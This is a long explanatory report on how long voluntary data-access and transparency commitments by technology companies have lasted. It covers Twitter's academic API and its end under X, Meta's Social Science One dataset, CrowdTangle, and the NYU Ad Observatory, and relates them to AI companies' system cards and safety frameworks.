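# How durable voluntary transparency commitments by technology companies have been

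## What counts as a voluntary transparency commitment, and how to tell whether it lasted

A voluntary transparency commitment is a public promise or standing practice by which a company gives outsiders data, tools or information that no law required when it began. Social media companies made many such commitments. Twitter let outside software collect public posts for free from 2006, and Facebook later offered academics and journalists CrowdTangle, a free tool for following public posts. AI companies now make similar commitments by publishing test results for new models and policies on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

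Much of researchers' access to social media has since shrunk. In *Post-Post-API Age*, Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) place its best years after about 2010 and the start of its decline in 2018. They also describe a newer period in which the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest services to give researchers access. The record of how long the earlier commitments lasted, and what ended them, is the closest thing to a track record for anyone now relying on AI companies' promises.

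### Channels and documents

An application programming interface (API) lets a program request data or use a model. For example, a researcher's script could request recent posts containing a given hashtag from Twitter's API and receive thousands of them in a form ready for analysis.

Scraping is the automated collection of what a website shows its visitors, without using the company's API. The activists and researchers behind Inside Airbnb scraped rental listings from Airbnb and found hosts with many separate properties, in some cities hundreds, although the company had argued that most hosts let a room or a single home. Scraping needs no permission from the company and lets researchers check the data it supplies. But it is slow, and Bastos and Walker (2018) explained in *Facebook's data lockdown is a disaster for academic researchers* that it takes more labour than using an API and yields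 far less data.

An API lets outsiders send requests to an AI model and study the answers, but the model itself stays on the company's computers. Some developers go further and publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Publishing weights therefore provides unusually durable access to that model, though the company can still decline to publish the weights of its next one.

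A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a document that a company publishes with an AI model to report the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 disclosed that the model refused malicious requests less often than the models it was compared with in one set of tests, run without the extra safeguards used in production. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers similar topics and has chapters on biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities.

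A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's framework, for example, separates the ability to help make known chemical and biological weapons from the ability to help make novel ones. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 at the lower of those two levels, then released it with expanded biological safeguards. At least 12 companies had such a framework by late 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

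### What open access produced

Outsiders want access because companies have little reason to publish findings that embarrass them, and because some questions concern people who never use the product. *The Case for Transparency* (Shiffman and Silverman, 2025), a George Washington University report, has the fullest collection of examples. During the 2024 British election campaign, reporters at Australia's ABC News used CrowdTangle and Facebook's advertising archive to expose five pages, based in Nigeria, that spread Russian talking points and support for the Reform UK party. Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut them down. ABC News also uncovered people who put AI-generated faces on stolen videos of women and used the fake personas to sell pornographic subscriptions. Munmun De Choudhury used data from Twitter's API to show that a person's posts could help predict the onset of depression. In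 Myanmar, Ray Serrato analysed about 15,000 Facebook posts by supporters of a hardline nationalist group and documented a surge in anti-Rohingya activity, months before Facebook accepted that it had failed to deal with hate speech there.

Of the report's 17 cases, 11 used an official company tool that the report lists as defunct or discontinued. Its two authors, who had both worked at CrowdTangle, asked former platform employees, researchers and journalists for examples and added well-known ones. They gave particular weight to programmes that companies had shut down. Because this was not a random sample, the cases show that open access could lead to real changes, but not how often it did. Some of the causal links are also weak. For example, the report credits a June 2019 *New York Times* article with prompting YouTube to change its recommendations a week before the article was published,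 but the YouTube announcement it cites dates from January.

In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) searched eight databases and found 33,306 studies based on Twitter data between 2006 and 2024, with 610,738 citations across 16 disciplines. The number of studies grew by a median of 25% a year until 2023. It fell by 13% after Twitter began to charge for data, and Murtfeldt and colleagues expect a further decline because much of the 2024 work probably relied on data collected earlier. The volume of studies partly reflects how easy Twitter data was to get. A review described in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) found that nearly half the platform studies in ten leading journals from 2017 to 2021 used Twitter data alone, although Twitter had fewer users than its main rivals.

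The hope is that openness about AI models will lead more people to look for dangerous behaviour before it does harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open weights let more people test a model for vulnerabilities but also make its safeguards easier to remove. Openness had a drawback on social media too, where it reduced users' privacy.

### Cambridge Analytica and the privacy reason

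In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge researcher acting through a separate company, used a Facebook personality quiz to collect data about the people who took it and about their friends, who had not taken it. He and Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, matched the resulting personality scores to American voter records. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, alleged that the quiz had reached 250,000 to 270,000 US users and, through them, 50 to 65 million friends. That December the FTC ruled that Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data by deception.

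The story became a public scandal in March 2018. Early the next month, Facebook's chief technology officer announced nine restrictions on outside access and estimated that up to 87 million people had been affected. Until then, any app could read the posts and comments on any Facebook Page. From that day, new access required the company's approval (Schroepfer, 2018, *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*). Apps that relied on the APIs for events and groups lost access immediately, according to a developer notice (Facebook, 2018). Bastos and Walker named five widely used research programs that the changes broke.

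Facebook's 2018 restrictions did not match the abuse very closely. In April 2014, Facebook had announced that apps could no longer collect data on users' friends, and had given existing apps, including Kogan's, another year, so that access ended well before the scandal. The 2018 restrictions also covered the pages and groups where researchers studied public debate, and Bastos and Walker noted that several limits dated from February, before the scandal broke. Still, people who comment on a public page have some claim to privacy, and Kogan, who misused the access, was an academic. Bernhard Rieder, who built one of the research tools that the restrictions broke, had warned in 2013 that Facebook gave apps too much access.

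Since then, companies have often cited privacy when refusing researchers access to data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute finds that this can look disingenuous when they sell the same data to others. A fair test is whether the restriction covers the kind of data whose exposure caused the harm and also applies to paying customers.

### Three kinds of commitment

Companies commit themselves in different ways, and the differences affect what it costs them to stop.

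A standing practice is something a company does without promising to continue, such as Twitter's provision of a free API. Researchers built software and whole projects on the API, but Twitter could change or end it at any time, and there was no written promise to hold the company to.

An explicit promise has a text, so anyone can compare a company's conduct with what it signed. Examples include the safety commitments that leading AI companies gave the White House in July 2023 and the pledges that a wider group signed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. The text is a weaker standard than it looks, though, because the signatories can usually change it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI companies define the risks their commitments address, choose the criteria for judging them and revise the commitments unilaterally. A company can therefore fully keep its current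 promise and still give outsiders much less than it first offered.

Companies also make promises to head off a law. Facebook and Twitter opened archives of political advertising in 2018, while a bill that would have required them was pending in the US Senate. The incentive behind such a promise lasts about as long as the threat of a law. This motive is hard to prove because companies rarely admit to it, and the evidence is mostly timing.

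A voluntary commitment sometimes gains a legal backstop, meaning a statute, court ruling, contract or binding order that keeps access in place when the company would rather end it. For example, the Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to maintain advertising archives. Once such a duty applies, an archive's survival is poor evidence of the company's goodwill.

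### Five forms of restriction

A restriction is any change that leaves outsiders with materially less than before. It can take five forms, alone or in combination:

- Withdrawal: the company closes the tool or stops publishing the information, as Meta did with CrowdTangle in 2024.
- Pricing: the company charges for what used to be free. Twitter, which became X in 2023, set its enterprise API price at $42,000 a month, according to Murtfeldt and colleagues.
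- Narrower eligibility: the tool or its successor admits fewer people. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that some journalists and civil society groups find CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, harder to get into.
- Poorer data: the channel stays open and delivers less. After April 2018 Facebook's API for groups still supplied posts, but no longer the list of members.
- Legal threat: the company suspends the accounts of people who collect data, sends them warning letters or sues them. By 2025 lawsuits against nonprofit researchers had failed on the merits, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that the risk alone can deter research.

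Withdrawal is easy to see, but the other forms can leave a tool available after it has stopped being useful. In a hypothetical example, a video site opens a research API in 2020, and any university researcher can get a key within a week and download details of 100,000 videos a day, including comments. By 2024, approval takes nine months, the limit is 500 videos a day, and comments are no longer included. The site still advertises the API on its help pages, but a researcher who applies at the start of a six-week election campaign won't get a key until long after the campaign ends.

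Mimizuka and colleagues collected 180 survey responses and interviewed 19 researchers about the access programmes that platforms run under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Although the DSA requires platforms to offer access, most applicants had been rejected or had received no answer when they took the survey, and some who got access found the APIs unusable for their purpose.

### Measuring durability

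The durability of a commitment is the time from the original grant to the first material restriction. If a commitment began eight years ago and is still running, its durability is at least eight years, but the final figure is not yet known. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

How these unfinished cases are counted can change the answer. Suppose one commitment lasted two years, another lasted four, and a third has run for eight so far. The average of the two that ended is three years, but this leaves out the most durable commitment. Counting the third as if it ended today raises the average to four years and eight months, which is still a minimum. The median is four years however long the third continues, so it is the safer summary here.

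Compiling a fair list of cases is harder, because closures attract news stories, open letters and academic commentary, while tools that keep working attract none. *The Case for Transparency* emphasises closed programmes but includes some that were still open, such as Meta's advertising archive and the internet-shutdown alerts of the web security company Cloudflare. A list drawn only from press coverage would include few open programmes and make commitments seem shorter-lived than they are. Systematic surveys help to correct this. NetLab UFRJ's *Data Not Found* (2026) assesses data access at 15 platforms in the EU, the United Kingdom and Brazil, whether or not a platform has been in the news. But it is the first index of its kind, and a single assessment cannot show how long a commitment has lasted.

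The word "material" is also hard to apply. Shiffman and Silverman list Twitter's API as defunct, which is right for a researcher without a budget, but X still sells API access to companies that can pay for it. A workable test is whether people who relied on the access could still do the same work at a price a university or newsroom can afford.

Even that test leaves room for disagreement, because outsiders do different kinds of work. *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs* (Bastos, 2025) recounts that Twitter capped requests from its approved heavy users in 2009, which hurt anyone mapping who followed whom. After 2010 the company cut its free live sample from 5% of all public posts to 1%, but it later gave academics free access to the full archive, more than most had ever had. Twitter's openness lasted about three years if it ended with the first cap, and about seventeen if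 it ended when free research access did in 2023. The 2023 change is the one that stopped most researchers' work.

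## Twitter's free data for researchers and its end under X

For most of its history, Twitter's free data had large gaps. The API, which opened in 2006, eventually offered a user's latest 3,200 posts, a search covering about a week, and a live stream that was complete only for topics making up less than 1% of all public posts. A researcher who decided in December to study a November election was usually too late, unless they could pay Gnip, Twitter's data reseller, for older posts. Bastos also notes that although Twitter did not let researchers exchange full datasets, it let them exchange the posts' identification numbers, which a second team could use to download the same posts and check the first team's work.

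### The Academic Research track

On 26 January 2021, Twitter opened the Academic Research track, a free tier of its API for university researchers. It let them search the full archive back to 2006, which only paying customers had been able to do, and download 10 million posts a month, 20 times the standard free allowance. Tornes (2021) set out the company's conditions in *Enabling the future of academic research with the Twitter API*. Applicants had to be master's students, doctoral candidates, postdocs, faculty or research staff at an academic institution, and they needed a defined research project with no commercial purpose. Twitter reviewed each application by hand. Undergraduates, independent researchers and nonprofits were limited to the standard tier, though Tornes wrote that Twitter hoped to serve them later.

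Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022) tested the new access in *This Sample seems to be good enough!* and found its samples almost complete. The main gap was posts that users or Twitter had since deleted, so a study of past abuse might end up measuring how well Twitter had removed it.

Tornes also wrote that the company was "committed to continued support for academic researchers in the future". This was closer to an explicit promise than Twitter's long practice of leaving its API open, but it did not specify a minimum duration, a volume of data or a price.

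Twitter also released data that its public API did not supply. From 2018 it shared posts and account details from state-backed influence campaigns it had shut down, and this project became the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium. By the last release, the collection covered 115,474 accounts and dozens of operations in countries including Russia, Iran and China.

### The end of free access

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and immediately began cutting costs and staff, including people who worked on the research tools. Outside access to the Moderation Research Consortium's data ended after the takeover. The Academic Research track had been open for two years when, on 2 February 2023, Twitter gave a week's notice that it would end free access to the API, as Hendrix (2023) reported in *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*.

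Twitter missed its own deadline and published new prices at the end of March. In an April letter published by Common Dreams (2023), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for researchers' access, complained that Twitter had not used its academic advisory board or any of its other ways to consult researchers. The coalition said it had already helped nearly 50 affected projects.

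The cheapest plan for collecting data cost $100 a month and covered 10,000 posts, a thousandth of what academics had been getting for free. The next plan cost $5,000 for 1 million posts. Enterprise packages started at $42,000 a month, according to company documents described in WIRED's *Twitter's $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone*.

In January 2024 X announced a new Research API, but Burnat and Davidson (2025), in *The Accountability Paradox*, found no details or launch date as of December 2024. Academics pay the same rates as everyone else, except for access under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission has fined X over that access, and researchers have sued X over it in Berlin.

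### What a study costs in 2026

X changed its prices again in 2026, replacing its flat plans, by then $200 and $5,000 a month, with a charge for each item (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). According to X, reading a post through the API now costs half a cent, and reading a user profile costs one cent. Customers on this plan can read up to 3 million posts a month. Anyone who needs more has to negotiate an enterprise contract, for which X publishes no price.

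NetLab UFRJ, the Brazilian research group behind *Data Not Found*, compared the prices using a well-known 2018 study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral of how true and false news spread on Twitter. The study used about 4.5 million posts, plus another 10 million for modelling, and Twitter supplied the data. In 2022, any academic on the research track could have downloaded 14.5 million posts for free over two months. Under the 2023 prices, the same collection required an enterprise plan, which NetLab UFRJ puts at $42,500 for a month. At the 2026 rate of $0.005 per post, it costs $72,500.

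| Posts needed | 2022, Academic Research track | 2023 | Late 2026, pay-per-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Free | $100 | $50 |
| 1 million | Free | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 14.5 million | Free, over two months | $42,500 | $72,500, over five months |

NetLab UFRJ's cost calculation matches X's price list. The group overstated the problem, however, when it called the purchase technically unfeasible because of a cap of 2 million posts a month. X's *Usage and Billing* page confirms the cap, but a buyer could have spread the download over eight months. X raised the cap to 3 million between August and early October 2026, according to Xpoz (2026), which sells a competing data service. At that cap, the download would take five months, although the buyer would miss any posts that users deleted before they were downloaded.

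The new pricing helps a student who needs a few thousand posts once, but a million posts cost the same as in 2023. Above about 8.5 million posts, the pay-per-use charge exceeds the $42,500 that NetLab UFRJ lists as the monthly price of the 2023 enterprise plan, though X may quote a lower enterprise price today. *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics* (Smith, Gould and Manley, 2025) notes that urban researchers typically used more than a million posts, and gives examples of 11 million and 275 million. At the current rate, 11 million posts would cost $55,000.

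### The effect on research

Researchers published more than 17,500 papers based on Twitter data between 2020 and 2023, a figure that Samuel (2025) repeats in *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*. The figure shows how heavily researchers relied on the data, but it does not measure how much work stopped when free access ended.

The most direct evidence of how the loss of free data affected research comes from a survey that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research ran for Reuters in September 2023, answered by 167 academic and civil society researchers (Dang, 2023). They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones, including one about child safety on X, and 27 that had moved to another platform. Another 47 were continuing, some without a reliable supply of new data.

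The coalition sent the survey to its own members and to academic mailing lists. People whose work had suffered had more reason to reply, so the proportions cannot be applied to everyone who studied Twitter. The counts are more useful because they set a minimum. Changes at Twitter disrupted at least 104 projects within about seven months.

Of the 167 respondents, 104 also said they worried about legal action over their data or findings. In July 2023 X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical research about it. Samuel writes that most of the affected researchers cited fear of legal action as their reason for changing course, but Dang writes that most respondents blamed the API changes for cancelled or paused work.

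Researchers also lost shared tools. Media Cloud, a research service for searching news and social media, had disabled its Twitter search by November 2023, according to its *Update to Tooling* (2023). Researchers at Indiana University had built Botometer to estimate whether a Twitter account was automated. Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2023) that Botometer was effectively defunct.

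Twitter also removed some of the information that came with each post. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) identified adverts by a label that recorded which application had sent a post. During data collection, the study lost both its free access and the label, and paying for access would not have restored the label.

The effect on publications took longer to appear. Murtfeldt and colleagues first reported a 13% fall in Twitter studies in 2023, but they had finished their search that December, before databases could have listed all of the year's work. When they extended the count, they found that the number of studies rose 0.6% in 2023 and fell in 2024.

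The new prices were probably not the only cause of the decline. Smith and colleagues examined 1,409 papers that used social media data to study cities. Twitter was the most common source, but its share began to fall in 2022, before the company began charging researchers. They do not identify a definite cause, but suggest that interest in the platform may also have declined.

### Old datasets and scraping

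Some researchers also stood to lose data they had already collected. In spring 2023 the British newspaper *i* reported that Twitter had told academics who subscribed to its feed of 10% of all posts that they must either sign a new contract at $42,000 a month or delete their data and send screenshots as proof. The reported demand applied only to subscribers with a contract, not to everyone who had used the free API.

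After free access ended, existing collections of Twitter data became more valuable because few researchers could afford to replace them. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) describes research on X as limited to legacy datasets. Sharing these datasets also became harder. Murtfeldt and colleagues report that researchers now need permission each time they share posts' identification numbers, which they had long done to check each other's work.

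Scraping was the obvious alternative, but X restricted it through its terms of service. The terms had allowed crawling that followed the site's published instructions for crawlers. From September 2023 they banned all crawling and scraping without written consent. In November 2024 X added a penalty of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses more than a million in a day. The penalty equals 1.5 cents a post, three times what X now charges through its API.

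### The company's reasons

Musk blamed the February 2023 decision on "bot scammers & opinion manipulators", who he said were abusing the free API. In posts that Social Media Today (2023) reproduced, he argued that charging about $100 a month and verifying users' identities would largely solve the problem.

This is a poor explanation for closing the academic track. Spam bots need to publish posts, whereas researchers mostly need to read them, and Twitter had already checked who its academic users were. The free tier that survived in 2023 let programs publish up to 1,500 posts a month but not collect other people's, which is roughly the opposite of how one would restrict bots. The change also disabled Botometer, which Musk had cited when arguing about the number of bots on Twitter. X's 2026 prices fit the stated reason better, because publishing a post with a link costs 20 cents, 40 times as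 much as reading a post.

Financial pressure explains more of these decisions. A former employee told Dang that free academic access ended because Twitter urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs. This comes from a single anonymous source, but Twitter's finances support it: US advertising revenue had fallen by at least 55% year on year in every month since the takeover. Academics were never likely to bring in much, since nearly every researcher who spoke to Reuters said they could not afford the new prices. But a free programme needs staff to vet applications and answer questions, and Musk was dismissing staff. Cost-cutting could also explain the end of the Moderation Research Consortium, which spammers could not have used to post.

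In December 2022 Musk said that he had paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's data, and in July 2023, when Twitter limited how many posts people could view in a day, he blamed AI companies for scraping the site. Burnat and Davidson suggest that the end of free access was linked to X's own AI plans, and place it within three months of the launch of Grok, the chatbot built into X. But Grok launched in November 2023, nine months after Twitter announced that free access would end.

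X could have made AI companies pay for data without charging universities, whose free access already excluded commercial use. It could also have banned AI training in its contracts, as its developer terms have done since June 2025. Nor does X object to AI companies in general. It gives API customers up to 20% of what they spend as credit for models from xAI, Musk's AI company.

X continued to sell its data throughout. Burnat and Davidson rated commercial partners' access to X as extensive at the end of 2024, more than a year after the academic programme closed. The sales are consistent with a company seeking revenue, and hard to reconcile with the idea that outside access was itself the danger. Because it still sells data, X also still runs most of the systems that a free research programme would need.

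### The published recommendation algorithm

Musk promised more openness than Twitter's previous owners had offered about one thing, how the site chose which posts to recommend. On 31 March 2023 the company published much of the code that did this. People could see, for example, that the ranking formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Within hours they had also found code that labelled authors as Democrats, Republicans or Elon Musk. Twitter's engineers removed the labels after saying that they used them only to gather statistics.

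The release left out the ranking models' training data and numerical parameters, and the code for recommending adverts. Outsiders could therefore study the system's design but could not rerun it to find out why a particular post had spread.

The public code also went out of date. X changed it somewhat in the first few months, then left it almost untouched for about two years, until an update in September 2025. Anyone who relied on it in the meantime may have been studying a system that X had already replaced.

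On 10 January 2026, Musk made a more specific promise that X would publish its new algorithm within seven days, including the code for both ordinary posts and adverts, and would repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed. X published code for the new system on 20 January, three days late. The schedule would have required 11 more releases by early December. The January release alone doesn't show that X kept the promise, because the code released in 2023 was also current when it was published.

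## Meta's research partnerships, CrowdTangle and the Content Library

On 9 April 2018, five days after restricting its APIs over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) promised academics a new, more tightly controlled form of access to data for research into its effect on elections. Scholars would decide what to study. By the end of 2024, the company had closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts, and moved most outside research into closed computing environments from which researchers can take little data.

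### Social Science One

In *Facebook Launches New Initiative to Help Scholars Assess Social Media's Impact*, Facebook executives Schrage and Ginsberg (2018) set out the terms of the initiative. A commission of academics would choose the topics and select researchers after peer review. Charitable foundations would pay for the work, and Facebook would have no right to review the findings before publication.

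Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford designed the partnership and ran it through a new organisation, Social Science One. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (2019), they explained that companies let employees and consultants see almost everything but control what they publish, while outside academics can publish freely but see very little. Under their model, a commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, see Facebook's data and internal workings, and give up the right to publish from them. Outside researchers would apply for particular datasets and publish whatever they found. The commission could vouch for the data without revealing trade secrets.

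Facebook could reject a proposal or a paper only if it broke the law or endangered users' privacy, according to Social Science One's *Facebook Project FAQ*. If the company withheld relevant data, the commission had a duty to tell the public, which was the only sanction it had.

The main dataset arrived about a year and a half late. The Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit that organised the peer review, began taking proposals in July 2018. Nelson (2019) reported in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* that by August 2019 the programme had selected 83 scholars, but they had only part of the data they expected, and some could not complete their research. The foundations gave Facebook until 30 September to deliver the rest.

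In mid-September Facebook released an interim dataset of about 32 million links. It recorded how often people had shared each link publicly, but not who had seen or clicked it. The foundations decided not to extend their support, and one of them, the Hewlett Foundation, announced that the original project would wind down by the end of the year.

Facebook released the full dataset in February 2020. It covered 38 million links and contained more than 10 trillion figures on how many people had viewed, clicked, shared or reacted to them, with breakdowns by country, age and gender. King and Persily wrote in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that the work took twenty months instead of the two they had expected. They spent most of that time negotiating with Facebook over privacy and the law. Facebook sometimes argued that the EU's data protection law and its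 own privacy order with the FTC barred researchers from analysing data on individuals, even with the names removed.

King and Persily disagreed with that reading, but they acknowledged that it was Facebook, not them, that had paid a $5 billion fine after Cambridge Analytica. The FTC announced the fine in July 2019, a year after the call for proposals, so the fine cannot explain the whole delay. Facebook also had no systems for sharing data securely when it made the promise, and dozens of employees had to build them.

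### How noise protected users and limited research

According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), the project first planned to rely on k-anonymity, which makes each person in a dataset look the same as several others. After more than a year of discussion, the two sides settled on differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that they look almost the same whether or not they include any one person.

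Facebook also used noise in selecting links for the dataset. It added a random number to each link's count of public shares and included the link if the total was more than 100. The random number came from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 5, so it was usually small. A link with exactly 100 shares had a 50% chance of being included, and a link with 90 shares had a chance of about 7%.

Facebook also added noise to the counts of what users did, which obscured small patterns but still let researchers measure large ones. If the noise typically moves a count by about 40, a true count of 50 clicks is almost useless on its own. But if a researcher adds up 10,000 such counts, the total of 500,000 is typically off by only about 4,000, because most of the random errors cancel out.

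The noise can also bias a statistical analysis. In a simple regression, noise in the explanatory variable shrinks the estimated slope to

true slope × V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of the true values and N is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the effect looks half as large as it is. In more complicated models the noise can exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, developed corrections that remove this bias from linear regressions, at the cost of less precise estimates.

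Researchers still could not study some subjects. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) limited their study of US news to the 1% of websites with the most views, partly because noise would have made the figures for smaller sites unreliable. The top 1% accounted for over 77% of views, so the limit was reasonable for studying what most Americans saw, but it would not work for a study of a small extremist site or a local paper.

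### The missing half of US users

On 10 September 2021 Facebook told researchers that the US part of the dataset was incomplete. It had left out everyone whose political leaning Facebook could not detect, roughly half of its US users. Facebook estimated US users' leanings from the political pages they engaged with, and sorted people into five groups from most liberal to most conservative. Data from other countries was not affected. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly describes the missing people as users with identified political preferences.

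The error affected any study that used the US figures before the correction. Facebook acknowledged that it affected an unknown number of papers, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Fraxanet and colleagues cite two earlier studies of American users, by Guess and colleagues and by Bailey and colleagues, that used the dataset. Both came out in 2021, before Facebook announced the error.

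The best evidence of how much the error mattered is an addendum by Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), which repeats the analysis in their July 2021 research note with corrected data. It compares the dataset with a representative panel of internet users. Fake news made up 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in the panel, 10% in the original dataset and 7% in the corrected one. The main finding, that the dataset exaggerated the role of fake news, still held, but the exaggeration fell from about four times to about three. The remaining exaggeration came from the 100-share rule, because people share fake news publicly more often than other links.

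The mistake therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, so deliberate deception is unlikely. But it went unnoticed for 19 months after the full release. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found it by comparing the dataset with a report on popular posts that Facebook published in August 2021, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that outsiders could not check the dataset against any other source. That was true until Facebook published the August report, and Giglietto found the error within weeks of its release.

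King and Persily confirmed in 2020 that Facebook had kept its promise not to interfere in the choice of researchers or the publication of results. The company later extended the dataset to 46 countries, and Giglietto and Marino (2026), in *Beyond the share button*, used it to study links shared as late as 2022. So the partnership produced a useful dataset that remained in use after the original funding ended. King and Persily nevertheless concluded that goodwill was not enough, and asked regulators to protect this kind of research explicitly and to require companies to share data for it.

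### The NYU Ad Observatory

In 2020, researchers at New York University released Ad Observer, a browser extension that let them study Facebook's adverts without asking the company for data. When a volunteer who had installed the extension opened Facebook, it copied the adverts on the page, along with Facebook's explanation of why the person was seeing each one, and sent the copies to the researchers. The explanations were valuable because Facebook's public archive of political adverts did not show how advertisers had targeted them.

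In October 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook wrote to the researchers. It told them to shut down the extension and delete the data by the end of November or face further action, but they refused.

On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Fortune (2021) reported that they also lost access to Facebook's archive of political adverts, but that the extension was still sending them data. Although Facebook had no simple way to switch off software on other people's computers, disabling the accounts did more to obstruct the team's other research than to stop the data collection it objected to.

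Facebook objected that the extension collected usernames, links to profiles and other information, some of it not public, including from people who had not agreed to take part. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reviewed the extension before recommending it and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends, according to Geek News Central's *FTC Pushes Back Against Facebook's Removal of NYC Ad Observatory* (2021). U.S. senators wrote in their *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory* (2021) that NYU and independent researchers had confirmed that it gathered nothing outside the frame of each advert. Both accounts may be partly right, since that frame includes the advertiser's name. But advertisers who pay to reach strangers have a much weaker claim to privacy than the friends whose data reached Cambridge Analytica.

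Facebook also said that it had acted in line with its privacy programme under the FTC order, a 2012 settlement that the FTC had tightened after Cambridge Analytica. Two days later Samuel Levine, an FTC official, called the claim inaccurate in a published letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. He wrote that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that the agency hoped Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

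Facebook then explained that the researchers had broken the privacy terms it wrote in response to the order, not the order itself, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*. A company can rewrite its own terms, unlike a regulator's order. Facebook had cited the same order during the negotiations with Social Science One. The FTC's letter did not settle whether Facebook could have given those researchers data on individuals, but it showed that the regulator was more open to exceptions than Facebook had suggested.

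AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit based in Berlin, shut down a similar project in July 2021 because it feared a lawsuit from Facebook. About 1,500 volunteers had installed its browser extension so that it could study which posts Instagram, another Facebook service, put at the top of their feeds. Facebook had told AlgorithmWatch in May that the project broke Instagram's terms of service, but it denied having threatened to sue.

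### The 2020 election studies

While Facebook was trying to stop the NYU extension, it was helping other academics run experiments that no outsider could have run alone. Around the 2020 US election, the company altered what thousands of consenting users saw and measured whether their political attitudes changed. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

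The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the papers' content. But Meta's employees handled the raw data, and Meta had to approve the experimental designs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that the academics' two leaders already had ties to Meta and could recruit only people who had worked with the company through Social Science One.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project and assessed it in *Science* alongside the first papers. He judged the research trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission", as a model for future work. The academics could report any result, but they depended on Meta to tell them what data existed and which questions those data could answer.

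Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object to how the project decided which results were statistically significant. One experiment paid people to stop using Facebook for several weeks and found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among them. The result had a p-value of 0.015 before correction for the number of outcomes tested. The correction raised it to 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05, and the team treated the result as not significant. In an earlier study of whether Facebook improved well-being, Meta's researchers had used a looser limit of 0.1, which the corrected result would have met.

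Meta's studies applied different standards, but that is not a good reason to doubt the election paper. When a study tests many outcomes, some results will appear significant by chance. Researchers normally correct for this, so the earlier work's looser standard is harder to defend than the election paper's.

The dispute in *Science* in 2024 was more serious. It concerned one of the 2023 papers, by Guess and colleagues, which compared people who kept Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with people who saw posts in reverse chronological order. The chronological group saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which seemed to show that the algorithm reduced misinformation.

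Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted 63 temporary measures. These changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which the experiment's control group used. Even if the comparison is accurate for late 2020, it may therefore be a poor guide to Facebook in an ordinary month.

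According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, reviewers and editors did not know about the measures when they assessed the papers. They compare the episode to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. The comparison describes the effect on the results well, but it also suggests that Facebook acted in order to influence the study. There is little evidence of that, and Facebook had an obvious reason to act during a disputed election. Some of the changes were also public. *The New York Times* reported in November 2020 that Facebook had temporarily given more weight to trustworthy publishers. The arrangement was weak because only Meta had a full record of the changes, and the academics had no independent way to find out what was missing.

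### CrowdTangle and the lists of top posts

Facebook bought CrowdTangle in November 2016 and soon made it free for news publishers. Users could search posts by public pages and groups, see how many likes, comments and shares each had received, and follow a topic as it spread. Fact-checkers and human rights groups also used it. In May 2019 Social Science One began taking applications from academics for access to CrowdTangle's API, which gave them data to work with while they waited for the links dataset.

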